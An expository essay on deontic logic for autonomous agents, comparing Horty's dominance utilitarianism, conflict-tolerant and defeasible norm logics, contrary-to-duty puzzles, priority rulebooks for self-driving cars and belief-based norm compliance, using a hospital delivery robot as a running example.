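Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, the theory behind Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker, uses no probabilities. He developed it in his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). *Agency and obligation* (1996) had already adapted the dominance ordering from the theory of choice under uncertainty. The definitions, which Shea-Blymyer sets out in full, build on one another:

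- *Choices.* H(m) is the set of histories that pass through the moment m, and Choice(α, m) divides it into the actions K, K′ and so on that are open to agent α.
- *Values.* Value(h) is a real number that rates the history h for all agents alike.
- *States.* A state S is a combination of actions by all the other agents.
- *Dominance.* K ≼ K′ if, in every state S, Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in K ∩ S and every h′ in K′ ∩ S. K′ strictly dominates K, written K ≺ K′, if K ≼ K′ but not K′ ≼ K.
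- *Optimal actions.* Optimal(α, m) contains the actions that no other action strictly dominates.
- *Obligation.* α ought to see to it that A if A holds on every history of every optimal action.

(Horty's "optimal" corresponds to Sen's "maximal", since an optimal action only has to be undominated.)

For the hospital robot, let the value of a history be 20, minus the minutes the delivery takes, minus 15 for each norm the robot violates. These numbers are invented. Q stands for squeezing past the patient.

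| Option | Case A: routine | Case B: urgent, authorised | Case C: urgent, not authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| L | 14 | −1 | −1 |
| S | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimal | L | S | Q |

Since the times are certain and nobody else's choice matters, the robot ought to choose the action with the highest value. It ought to go by the lobby in Case A, use the corridor in Case B and squeeze past the patient in Case C. An agent with finitely many actions always has at least one optimal action, so it cannot be left with the empty choice set that stopped the filter in Case C.

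### Two optimal actions

Now suppose the patient in Case A chooses whether to move on after 2 minutes or after 10. The other times stay the same.

| Option | Patient leaves after 2 minutes | Patient leaves after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| W | 18 | 10 |
| L | 14 | 14 |
| S | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 4 |

Waiting and taking the lobby each dominate S and Q. Neither dominates the other, because waiting is better if the patient leaves early and worse if not. Both are therefore optimal. The robot ought to wait or take the lobby, but neither is obligatory on its own. The norms in Case A led to the same result without any values.

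If locked doors removed S and Q from the robot's options, the two optimal actions would cover every possible history. The robot's obligations would then be even weaker, since it would have to bring about only what was going to happen anyway.

A simpler theory would give an answer here. The lecture notes *Seeing to it that and Obligations* consider reducing an agent's duty to ensure a result to a claim about the best histories, namely that the agent ensures the result in all of them. On this reading, the robot ought to wait, because in the best history, with a value of 18, it waits and the patient leaves early. But this repeats the gambler's mistake, since the robot doesn't control when the patient leaves. *Agency and obligation* argues, partly for this reason, that the dominance account is superior, or at least that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case.

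Dominance avoids the mistake but ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose the hospital knows that nine patients in ten leave after 2 minutes. Waiting then has an average value of 17.2, against 14 for the lobby, and most people would wait. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds probabilities to the theory so that obligations can depend on what the agent believes.

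### What the agent may do

Permission in this theory is the dual of obligation. An agent is permitted something if some optimal action leaves it possible. So an agent may perform only optimal actions.

Where the times are certain, the robot is therefore forbidden to wait in Case A, because the lobby is 4 points better, even though the hospital's norms allowed both options. The ranking turns a preference for speed into a duty and leaves the robot no way to do more than its duty. That may suit a delivery robot, but a hospital that wanted to let its staff choose the route could not express this by ranking one route above the other.

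Permission is weak when applied to a result, because a result can be permitted even if every action that guarantees it is forbidden. In the model where the patient may leave early, the parcel arrives within 5 minutes if the robot waits and the patient leaves after 2 minutes. Waiting is optimal, so delivery within 5 minutes is permitted. Lyon and van Berkel read a formula that permits a result as "agent i is permitted to see to it that" the result holds. But the only actions that guarantee delivery within 5 minutes are S and Q, which are both forbidden. In Shi's terms, the robot is permitted to admit the result but not to ensure it.

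### Are the obligations redundant?

To work out its obligations, an agent must first find its optimal actions, and once it has found them it can simply perform one. Its strongest obligation is to do something optimal, and all its other obligations follow from that one. So the obligations appear to contribute nothing to the decision. The model checker of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas works in this order, finding the optimal actions before it tests what they guarantee.

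Pearl comes close to making this objection. He points out that most proposed principles of deontic logic can be refuted by choosing suitable beliefs, utilities and causal relations. One of the few that can't is that if you ought to do A given C, it is not the case that you ought to refrain from A given C. He wonders what use a logic made up of these few principles would be, when applying it requires a full specification of the beliefs, utilities and causes anyway.

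One could reply that the obligations are for auditors. An inspector wants to know whether the robot ever has a duty to enter the sterile corridor without authorisation, which is hard to see from a table of values for thousands of situations. I think this reply succeeds, but the objection still holds for the robot, which learns nothing from the audit. The audit is also informative only if the robot acts on the values that the inspector examined. If its software approximates them badly, the robot may often fail to meet its obligations, even if the obligations themselves are faultless.

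Designers might also state obligations before anybody knows the values. Lyon and van Berkel make this formally possible with an equivalent semantics that marks some worlds as optimal and omits utilities. The hospital can then require the robot to stay out of the corridor, and derive consequences, without deciding how many minutes an infection is worth. This escapes the circle, since the robot receives information it could not have worked out for itself, but the information comes from the hospital's norms rather than a ranking. Requiring the robot to do W or L also leaves the choice between them open, because infinitely many rankings are consistent with that requirement, including some on which L is better and some on which W is.

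An engineer could also save an agent time by calculating the best actions in advance and storing the result as a rule, such as "with a routine parcel, stay out of the corridor". The objection applies only to agents that can find the best actions when they need them, and a robot with only seconds to decide may be unable to. For such a robot, the rule is useful as long as the values and the building haven't changed since the calculation.

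The remaining reply is that obligations explain choices. Lyon and van Berkel value their proofs as explanations, and a nurse who asks why the robot took the long way round may prefer "it must not enter the sterile corridor" to "the lobby scored 14". But obligations derived from values include side effects. Suppose the lobby route passes the gift shop. In the version of Case A with certain times, the lobby is the only optimal action, so the robot ought to see to it that it passes the gift shop. A correct proof of this obligation would not explain why the robot chose the lobby. A good explanation would require knowing which features of the lobby made it the best route, and that information is in the values.

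### Where the values come from

The designer only has to rank the histories, because dominance depends only on which histories are better than which. Doubling every value, or replacing the values with ranks, would not change any obligation. Calculating expected utility would also require the designer to specify how much better one history is than another.

Someone still has to provide the ranking, and small changes to it can change what the robot ought to do. In Case C, squeezing past the patient beats the sterile corridor by 4 to 3, because it is a minute faster and each violation carries a penalty of 15. If the hospital raised the penalty for n2 to 17, squeezing past would score 2, and the robot would have a duty to enter the corridor instead. The seemingly moral judgement that the robot ought to squeeze past the patient therefore depends on a difference of one minute and on the assumption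 that the two violations are equally bad.

The values are also assumed to be the same for everybody, so a single number has to cover the ward's interest in a quick delivery, the patient's in not being jostled and the infection-control team's in a clean corridor. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* describes the book's utilitarian emphasis as perhaps its principal limitation. If n1 holds because the hospital promised it to its surgeons, whatever the consequences, nothing in the theory represents that promise.

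### Why dominance often fails to rank actions

One action dominates another only if its worst result in each state is at least as good as the other's best result in that state. A single bad history, however unlikely, can prevent this.

Suppose that once in ten years a fire alarm holds up any robot in the lobby or the passage for an hour, but a robot that had squeezed past the patient at once would avoid the delay. On that day, the lobby has a value of −46 and waiting has a value of −50, while squeezing past still has a value of 4. Neither waiting nor the lobby now dominates squeezing past in Case A. Squeezing past therefore becomes optimal, and the rare alarm makes it permissible for the robot to jostle the patient every day.

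An obligation has to hold on every history of every optimal action, so adding an action to the optimal set can remove obligations but never add any. The more realistically a model covers the mishaps that could happen to a hospital robot, the fewer duties the robot is likely to have. A designer could leave out the rare mishaps, but would then be making unstated judgements of probability.

### When dutiful agents do badly together

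Turrini, Parent and colleagues, in *Contrary-To-Duties in Games*, give an example in which every agent does its duty and the result is worse for all of them. One player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Without negotiating, each decides at the same moment whether to give away none, one or both. A player's utility is the number of shoes it ends up with, plus one for each matching pair. Unlike Horty, they give each player its own ranking of the outcomes. A player's utility is then:

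| The player gives | Other gives none | Other gives one | Other gives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| one | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Keeping both shoes is best whatever the other player does, so each player ought to keep both. Each then gets a utility of 2, but if each had given one shoe, both players would have had a pair and a utility of 3.

Altruism doesn't help. If each player's duty is to do what is best for the other, each ought to give away both shoes, so they swap everything and again get 2 each. In both versions the players do better by taking the second-best option, giving one shoe. Turrini and colleagues express this option as an obligation that applies once a player has departed from its main duty: a player who gives anything away ought to give only one. They call the outcome in which each gives one optimal, with the maximum of 3 for both. A player can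 in fact get 6 if the other gives everything away, but this is the only outcome in which both get at least 3.

A selfish player has no reason to accept second best, though. If it expects the other player to give one shoe, it gets 4 by keeping both of its own and 3 by giving one. With only these two options, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting from an arrangement that is good for both.

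It might seem that the fault lies in the separate rankings, and that Horty's single value for everybody would avoid it. Let the value of an outcome be the sum of the two utilities:

| The player gives | Other gives none | Other gives one | Other gives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| one | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| both | 6 | 5 | 4 |

No row dominates any other, so all three options are optimal. This removes the bad advice but leaves the players with no informative duties. They may still both keep their shoes, for a total of 4, without either having done anything wrong.

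Treating the two players as a group doesn't fully solve the problem either. The group ought to reach a total of 6, which it can do if each player gives one shoe or if one gives both and the other none. Every individual option belongs to one of these combinations, so the group's duty doesn't determine what either player should do. Shea-Blymyer reports a related result from Horty's *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism*. Agents who take future choices into account reach an equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing its action alone, but it may not be the best one for the group. They can be sure of the best outcome only if they cooperate.

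An outside authority could require each player to give one shoe. The players couldn't derive this norm from their own rankings, so the redundancy objection doesn't apply to it. But an agent that derives all its obligations from its own ranking would never arrive at it.

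## Conflicting norms and duties that follow a violation

Norms that come from outside an agent can conflict, as the hospital's do in Case C, where the parcel is urgent and no nurse has authorised the robot to use the sterile corridor. The robot violates a norm whatever it does, and the violation may create new duties, such as having a contaminated corridor cleaned. An agent needs guidance both when it can't satisfy all its norms and after it has broken one, but standard deontic logic (SDL) fails in both situations.

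### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose that p is both obligatory and forbidden, and let q be any statement at all. SDL then proves that q is obligatory:

1. p → (¬p → q). A statement and its opposite together imply anything.
2. O(p → (¬p → q)). By necessitation, every theorem is obligatory.
3. Op → O(¬p → q), by axiom K.
4. Op → (O¬p → Oq), by K again.
5. Oq, since both Op and O¬p hold.

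Logicians call this explosion. The proof doesn't use D, the axiom that rules out conflicts, so a designer can't prevent explosion by dropping D. In Case C, p is "the robot uses the sterile corridor (S) or squeezes past the patient (Q)". Norm n3 requires p, because only S and Q are fast enough, while n1 and n2 together forbid it. The robot therefore ought to wait, ought not to wait, and ought to throw the parcel into a fountain. Every conflict produces the same list of obligations, so the robot can't use the list to distinguish a trivial conflict from a serious one.

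### Chisholm's puzzle

Conflicts can also appear among norms that seem perfectly consistent. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the standard example in 1963:

1. A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence states a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because the man has violated another obligation. Let g be "he goes" and t "he tells them". The obvious translation into SDL is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g, and two steps lead to a conflict:

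| Step | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic detachment | Og and O(g → t) | Ot |
| Factual detachment | ¬g and ¬g → O¬t | O¬t |

Deontic detachment derives obligations from what the man ought to do, and factual detachment derives them from what he actually does. Neither creates a conflict alone, but together they imply both that he ought to announce his visit and that he ought not to.

Pigozzi and van der Torre show that other translations make one of the sentences redundant. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first, because in every ideal world the man goes. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns their house down. If the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that he doesn't go.

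The hospital could easily write norms that give a robot conflicting duties after a violation. Suppose a robot must stay out of the sterile corridor. If it enters, it must call a cleaner, and if it stays out, it must not call, since a false alarm closes the corridor. Once the robot has entered, under deontic detachment it must not call, because it ought to have stayed out, but under factual detachment it must call, because it did enter. A robot that used both would lose all guidance just after contaminating the corridor.

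Hansson's conditional obligations avoid the conflict. The man's options, from best to worst, are to go and tell them he is coming, go without telling them, stay home and say nothing, and stay home but say he is coming. On this ranking he ought to go, he ought to tell them given that he goes, and he ought not to tell them given that he doesn't. But the logic allows only deontic detachment, so it still implies an unconditional obligation to tell them he is coming, even if he won't go.

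An agent can get better advice if the condition includes every fact it can't change. Hansson described this as having to "make the best out of the sad circumstances". While the man still has time to leave, he ought to go and to tell them he is coming. Once it is too late, his staying home belongs in the condition, and he ought to say nothing. The agent must therefore distinguish settled facts from its own plans. If a robot treated its plan to enter the corridor as settled, it would call the cleaner even though it could still stay out.

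### The fence

Considering when each duty applies can resolve some versions of the puzzle, since the duty to stay out of the corridor applies before the duty to call the cleaner. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised an example in which two such norms apply at the same time. A holiday cottage has a fence. It must not have one, but if it does, the fence must be white.

Let f be "there is a fence" and w "there is a white fence". In SDL, Ow follows from f and f → Ow by factual detachment. A white fence is a fence, so Ow implies Of, which conflicts with O¬f, the duty not to have a fence. The conflict results from combining factual detachment with SDL's principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

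Shea-Blymyer handles the example with Horty's value-based conditional obligation. The owner has three actions, worth 9 for no fence, 8 for a white fence and 7 for a fence of another colour. Having no fence is worth the most, so the owner ought to have none. Given a fence, only the other two actions count, and the owner ought to choose white. Both obligations hold even if the owner puts up a white fence, which violates the first and fulfils the second.

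This stops working when a fence is unavoidable. Every available action then guarantees a fence, so the owner trivially ought to see to it that there is one, and the norm against fences causes an explosion. Shea-Blymyer considers this a flaw, because people can reason about norms they are unable to meet and would still paint the fence white. In fact, white still has the higher value, 8 to 7, so the owner loses no guidance. But an inspector can no longer express the complaint that there ought to be no fence.

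Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that a fence owner, unlike a murderer, can undo the violation. A ranking of actions should therefore put removing the fence above painting it white, and white above black. A program that treats the fence as fixed will paint it without considering removal.

Defeasible logics often avoid the contradiction by no longer deriving the obligation to have no fence once there is one. This is known as the drowning problem, because the violated norm disappears, and with it any reason to take the fence down. Prakken and Sergot's regulations also require a fence if the cottage is near a cliff. The prohibition should therefore give way at a cottage on a cliff, which is an exception, but still apply inland, where a fence is a violation. A program that drops the obligation in both cases can't distinguish the violation from the exception.

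### Keeping as many norms as possible

In 2001 David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre added constraints to input/output logic. Their method sets aside just enough norms to restore consistency:

1. State what the obligations must be consistent with, such as the facts that the agent can't change.
2. Find every maximal set of norms whose obligations meet this constraint. A set is maximal if adding any other norm would break it.
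3. Derive the obligations that follow from each set.
4. Accept either the obligations that all the sets support (the sceptical policy) or those that at least one supports (the credulous policy).

For Case C, the procedure finds three sets. W is waiting and L is going by the lobby:

| Norms kept | Norm set aside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| n1 and n2 | n3 | the robot ought to do W or L |
| n1 and n3 | n2 | the robot ought to do Q |
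| n2 and n3 | n1 | the robot ought to do S |

The conflict doesn't make every act obligatory, but the logic still doesn't settle what the robot should do. Under the sceptical policy, the robot can conclude only that it shouldn't do both S and Q, which it couldn't do anyway. Under the credulous policy, it has an obligation to do S and another to do Q.

The method does better after a violation. Once the robot has entered the corridor, its obligations must be consistent with that fact, so it sets n1 aside and derives the duty to call a cleaner. Because n1 stays on the hospital's list, the robot can log that it set n1 aside and why. This reduces the drowning problem.

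Twenty separate conflicts, each between two norms, produce 2^20 maximal sets, or over a million. The robot would still need a reason to prefer one of them.

### Defaults with priorities

A ranking of norms can give an agent a reason to follow one norm over another when they conflict. Broersen and colleagues describe such priorities as an intuitively appealing way to model how conflicts are resolved, but they leave open whether the tools of defeasible reasoning suit obligations and permissions.

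In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty treats a norm as a default, which is much like a defeasible rule. The agent looks for a set of defaults that it can accept together. Roughly, an acceptable set contains exactly the defaults that pass three tests:

1. The default's condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted defaults.
2. The accepted defaults don't imply the opposite of its conclusion.
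3. No default of higher priority, whose own condition holds, contradicts it.

The ambulance at the park gate is subject to two norms, one that prohibits vehicles and one that requires entry in an emergency. If the emergency norm ranks higher, the prohibition fails the third test, and the ambulance ought to enter. Without a ranking, there are two acceptable sets, one for entering and one for staying out. Horty considers two readings of this result, in which the ambulance either faces a genuine dilemma or ought to do only what both sets support.

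Case C is harder because three norms conflict. Suppose the hospital ranks n2, the distance from people, above n3, the deadline, and n3 above n1, the ban on the corridor. Neither n2 nor n3 alone contradicts n1, because they require S only together. The third test compares defaults two at a time, so it never removes n1, and all three sets in the table remain acceptable despite the ranking.

The designer must let several norms jointly defeat another. A simple procedure does this by going through the norms from highest to lowest and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The robot keeps n2, which excludes Q, and then n3, which leaves only S. It drops n1, because n1 forbids S. This takes one consistency check per norm, instead of a search through all the maximal sets.

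### Sequences of obligations

A norm can also state what the agent must do if it fails to comply. Governatori and colleagues write such norms in defeasible logic with an operator, ⊗, which orders obligations in the way that ⊙ orders permissions. Their example is a contract:

Invoice ⇒O PayBy7Days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest

A customer who receives an invoice ought to pay within 7 days. A customer who misses that deadline ought to pay with 5% interest, and one who fails to do that ought to pay with 10%. The program derives a later obligation only after checking that each earlier one was in force and that the customer did not fulfil it.

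The program's conclusions still include the earlier obligations, so violations remain detectable. But on day 12 the customer can no longer meet the day 7 payment deadline, so an agent using these conclusions should act on the latest obligation it can still fulfil.

The formal test for a violation can be met when none has occurred, because it requires only that the facts include the opposite of the obligatory action or omit the action. On day 2, a customer who hasn't paid yet has violated nothing, but "PayBy7Days" is not among the facts, so the program already derives a duty to pay 5% interest. It does the same if the payment arrived but nobody recorded it. A designer can prevent both errors by requiring an explicit record of non-payment, which the system enters only after the deadline.

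The sequence also affects what counts as compliance. If the contract consisted of three separate norms, a customer who paid 10% interest would have violated two of them. With the single sequence, Governatori and colleagues count the customer as compliant, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time.

Counting payment as compliance seems right for a late fee, which sets a price on delay, but wrong for a fine. Governatori and colleagues use the same operator for Australia's ban on unlicensed credit activity, with a civil penalty of 2,000 units as the second element. An unlicensed lender who paid the penalty would then have complied with the rule, which the legislature probably did not intend. The hospital would have the same problem if it wrote "stay out of the sterile corridor ⊗ call a cleaner". Its robot could enter every day and remain compliant as long as it called a cleaner.

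### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

The methods described so far derive obligations. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) instead use priorities to rank possible courses of events directly, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, because a car often can't satisfy all its rules and must still act.

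A rule r assigns every trajectory x a number r(x), which measures how badly x violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A trajectory here includes the movements of everybody on the road. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, and the rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Grading violations gives the car a reason to brake even when it can't avoid a collision.

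A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some rules unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r on which x does worse, there is a rule of higher priority than r on which x does better. When all the rules form a single ranking, this is lexicographic order, as in a dictionary. The car compares trajectories on the highest-ranked rule, and on the next one only if they tie.

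Suppose a parked vehicle partly blocks an autonomous car's lane. The car can stop behind it, pass close by within the lane, or cross the lane marking to leave more room. If the top rule is to avoid getting stuck and lane keeping hasn't been ranked against clearance, stopping is the worst option and the other two are incomparable. The car passes close by if the designer ranks lane keeping higher, and crosses the marking if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues gave both rankings to the planner for nuTonomy's test car, and it produced the corresponding paths.

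Another test made a collision inevitable. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. Braking was limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 12.9 metres to stop. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. With a separate, higher-priority rule against collisions for which it would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

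Under the second order, the car accepted a faster collision to avoid blame. That order might well suit a manufacturer's lawyers better than it suits the passengers.

### The urgent parcel without an authorisation

The hospital's order, n2 above n3 above n1, is a small rulebook. Let n3 count the minutes by which a delivery misses the 5-minute limit, and let the other two norms count violations:

| Option | n2: too close to a person | n3: minutes late | n1: sterile corridor |
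|---|---|---|---|
| W (wait) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| L (lobby) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S (sterile corridor) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q (squeeze past) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Q does worst on n2, so the robot discards it. Of the rest, only S is on time, so the robot discards W and L and takes S, the sterile corridor. This violates n1, and the robot can report the violation because the table still records it.

The hospital can rank what happens after the violation in the same way. Because a rulebook ranks whole trajectories, a rule against leaving the corridor contaminated would place "enter and call a cleaner" above "enter and tell nobody". The robot then fulfils its contrary-to-duty obligation without detaching anything. In the fence example, if a first rule forbids fences and a second forbids fences that aren't white, having no fence ranks above having a white one, which ranks above having a black one.

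The outcome in Case C depends only on which norm ranks lowest, because each option violates exactly one norm. If n1 ranks lowest, the robot uses the corridor. If n2 does, it squeezes past the patient, and if n3 does, it goes by the lobby. Under the values in the previous section, Q was better than S because it was a minute quicker. That minute does not matter here because both deliveries are on time.

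### Who decides the order

Censi and colleagues argue that the rules and priorities for safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after a public debate, not by engineers. Manufacturers can settle the remaining details. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that complete coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

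Regulators could then publish a short rulebook for manufacturers to refine. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank in suitable ways, or adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference between trajectories. Adding a rule anywhere else might reverse one, so an engineer who adds a comfort rule halfway up the list may undo one of the regulator's decisions.

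However, public debate may not produce a single order. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules. Because these allow more than 10^35 possible orders, the researchers ranked groups of rules instead. They compared the preferences implied by this ranking, or rulebook, with human judgements about pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. The rulebook agreed with people 80.9% of the time, close to the 82.3% of a random forest, a machine-learning model trained on such judgements. The median annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so the rulebook matched the majority's view nearly as often as a typical annotator did.

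Agreement rose to about 86% when Chang and colleagues chose a separate group order for each scenario. Some of that rise was expected, because they selected the orders to fit the human judgements. One informative change involved pedestrians who walked up close to the car. The standard rulebook made the car change lanes to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues also suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

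The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs of trajectories differently. A regulator who fixed the order of the rules but let manufacturers define them would therefore leave some of these rankings to the manufacturers.

Researchers have also used rulebooks to plan routes and to search for situations in which a driving system fails. *ScenicRules* applied its rulebooks to two simulated drivers, one following hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. Depending on the driver and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of the runs violated at least one rule. Because the search targeted failures, these figures don't describe ordinary driving, but they show why a rulebook needs to rank violations instead of just rejecting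 them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates a driving controller on 25 rules. Two of them measure how closely the car follows a recorded human drive, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement, so a rulebook can include rules that aren't norms.

### Whether a higher norm should always win

In Case C, going through the lobby would make the parcel only one minute late. The robot contaminates a sterile corridor to save that minute, and it would do the same to save a second. Under a strict priority order, any violation of a higher norm, however small, is worse than any number of violations of lower norms, however serious.

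Chang and colleagues also score violations so that violating one rule is worse than violating all the rules ranked below it. A violated rule adds 2^m to the score, where m is the number of rules below it. In a ranking of four rules, the penalties are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating the top rule adds 8, while violating the other three adds 7.

For some norms this is what people want. Most would agree that no gain in comfort justifies hitting a pedestrian. Censi and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that keeping safety rules at the top lets a car learn its lower rules from data without compromising safety, even if somebody has tampered with the data. That argument doesn't apply to n3 and n1, because a hospital might well want to compare the harm of a minute's delay with that of a contaminated corridor.

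*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) keeps the order of the rules but gives each rule a threshold of acceptable violation, so that lower rules can decide between trajectories that stay below it. If the hospital tolerated deliveries up to one minute late, the lobby route would violate nothing and the robot would take it. But if that route took a few seconds longer, the robot would choose the corridor again.

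The thresholds for tolerating violations can also matter more than the order of priorities. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement, one of whom might step into the road. Avoiding collisions ranks first, then keeping to the lane, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car continues at full speed. If the designer accepts only a lower chance, the car brakes hard, or swerves if the designer also tolerates a one-metre departure from the lane. All three cars have the same priorities, so a regulator that published only the order would not know which behaviour it had approved.

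### Norms that nobody has ranked

Suppose the hospital's committee agrees that n2 comes first but can't decide how to rank n3 and n1. The robot can still reject squeezing past. It can also reject waiting, because going through the lobby would make it less late and is no worse on any other norm. That leaves the lobby and the sterile corridor, which are incomparable, as W and L were in Case A when battery use counted as well as time.

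Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they leave the details of behaviour to whoever builds the car. Yet their procedure has developers fill the gaps, because the planner needs a complete order. If the committee doesn't care which route the robot takes, it is harmless to let an engineer choose or to choose at random. But if the committee has left n3 and n1 unranked because its members disagree strongly, the engineer's choice determines whether the robot contaminates the corridor, and the committee may not learn of that choice until the contamination has happened.

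## Choosing the least violation under uncertain beliefs

A committee that can't agree on a strict order of norms could instead give each norm a number and have the robot minimise the total for the norms it violates. Engesser and Ciabattoni develop this idea into the most direct recent method for getting from a set of norms to a decision. Their method also covers an agent that is unsure of the facts, such as a robot that can't tell from a garbled message whether a nurse has authorised it to use the sterile corridor.

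### A deliberately small language

Engesser and Ciabattoni use a fragment of Minimal Deontic Logic, Brian Chellas's weak system that tolerates conflicts. In this fragment, an obligation or prohibition applies only to a single atom, such as "the robot uses the corridor", or to another norm, so a designer can't write that the robot ought to do A or B. The restriction follows the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which held that each command has a single goal. It also blocks Ross's paradox, because "post the letter or burn it" can't be the content of an obligation.

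Since the content of an obligation contains no "and", "or" or "not", a program can treat "using the corridor is obligatory" and "using the corridor is forbidden" as two unrelated atoms, like "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday". The program then needs only ordinary propositional logic. Both atoms can be true together, so a conflict no longer makes everything obligatory.

Conditional norms need more care. Let e be "an emergency vehicle is approaching" and r "the car moves right". The formula e → Or is true whenever e is false, so on a quiet street it would hold for any r at all, including "the car drives into a wall". The designer therefore lists conditional norms explicitly, as atoms of their own, and the logic adds a detachment axiom for obligations and another for prohibitions:

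- O(r | e) ∧ e → Or
- F(r | c) ∧ c → Fr

This is factual detachment, which derives duties from what is actually the case. There is no deontic detachment, which would derive duties from other duties, so the man in Chisholm's example, who stays at home, has a duty not to announce a visit and no duty to announce one.

### Norms that refer to beliefs

The language also has a belief operator, B. If c stands for "there is a cyclist to the right of the car", then Bc means that the car believes there is a cyclist there, and ¬B¬c means that it can't rule one out. An agent's beliefs are consistent but can be false, and the agent always knows what it believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni concede that perfect self-knowledge is a controversial assumption, but defend it for machines that have full access to their stored beliefs and reason about them without error.

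A designer who wants to protect cyclists can now forbid the car to move right under three different conditions:

| Norm | The car must not move right if |
|---|---|
| F(r \| c) | there is a cyclist |
| F(r \| Bc) | it believes there is a cyclist |
| F(r \| ¬B¬c) | it can't rule out a cyclist |

Suppose a van blocks the car's view, so the car has no belief either way about whether a cyclist is there. Whether the first prohibition applies depends on what is behind the van. The second doesn't apply, and the third does.

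### The optimisation problem

Engesser and Ciabattoni call the agent's task the Doxastic Norm Compliance Optimization Problem, "doxastic" meaning "concerning belief". Its description has three main parts:

1. *Fixed facts.* These are the atoms that are true or false whatever the agent does, including what it believes.
2. *Decision atoms.* The agent sets these directly, subject to a constraint. For the hospital robot, the constraint is that it takes exactly one of its four options.
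3. *Weighted norms.* Each obligation or prohibition has a positive whole number as its weight.

An agent violates an obligation if the norm exists, its condition holds and the agent doesn't do what it requires. Prohibitions work the same way in reverse. If the agent's beliefs leave some facts open, several situations are compatible with them, and the agent scores a decision d by the worst of these:

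cost(d) = the maximum, over all situations compatible with the agent's beliefs, of the total weight of the norms that d violates

The agent then chooses a decision with the lowest cost, which Engesser and Ciabattoni call subjectively optimal. An objectively optimal decision has the lowest cost in the actual situation.

In their example, the car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. The norm O(r | e), which requires moving right for an emergency vehicle, has weight 1. The norm F(r | c), which forbids moving right if there is a cyclist, has weight 2. The car has no belief about whether there is a cyclist.

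| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So the car doesn't move right. If there is a cyclist, this is also the best decision given the facts. If there isn't, the car has held up an ambulance unnecessarily, because moving right would have violated nothing.

### When the best decision by belief is best in fact

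Two conditions close this gap. The problem must be *local*: the conditions of all norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs, and the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists and about any part of a norm's content it doesn't control. The problem must also be *truthful*, meaning that the agent has no false beliefs about the fixed facts, though its knowledge may be incomplete. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that if both conditions hold, and every decision open to the agent is consistent with the facts and norms, each decision has the same degree of violation according to the agent's beliefs as it does in fact.

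They rewrite the car's norms to make them local, now with weight 1 each:

- Move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

The two norms can't both apply, so they never conflict. If the car has no belief about the cyclist, it violates nothing by staying where it is, and moving right carries a penalty of 1. This holds even if there is no cyclist.

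The ambulance is still stuck, though. Belief and fact now agree because the new norms require less of the car, which no longer commits a violation by holding up the ambulance when it can't rule out a cyclist. This may be a sensible norm.

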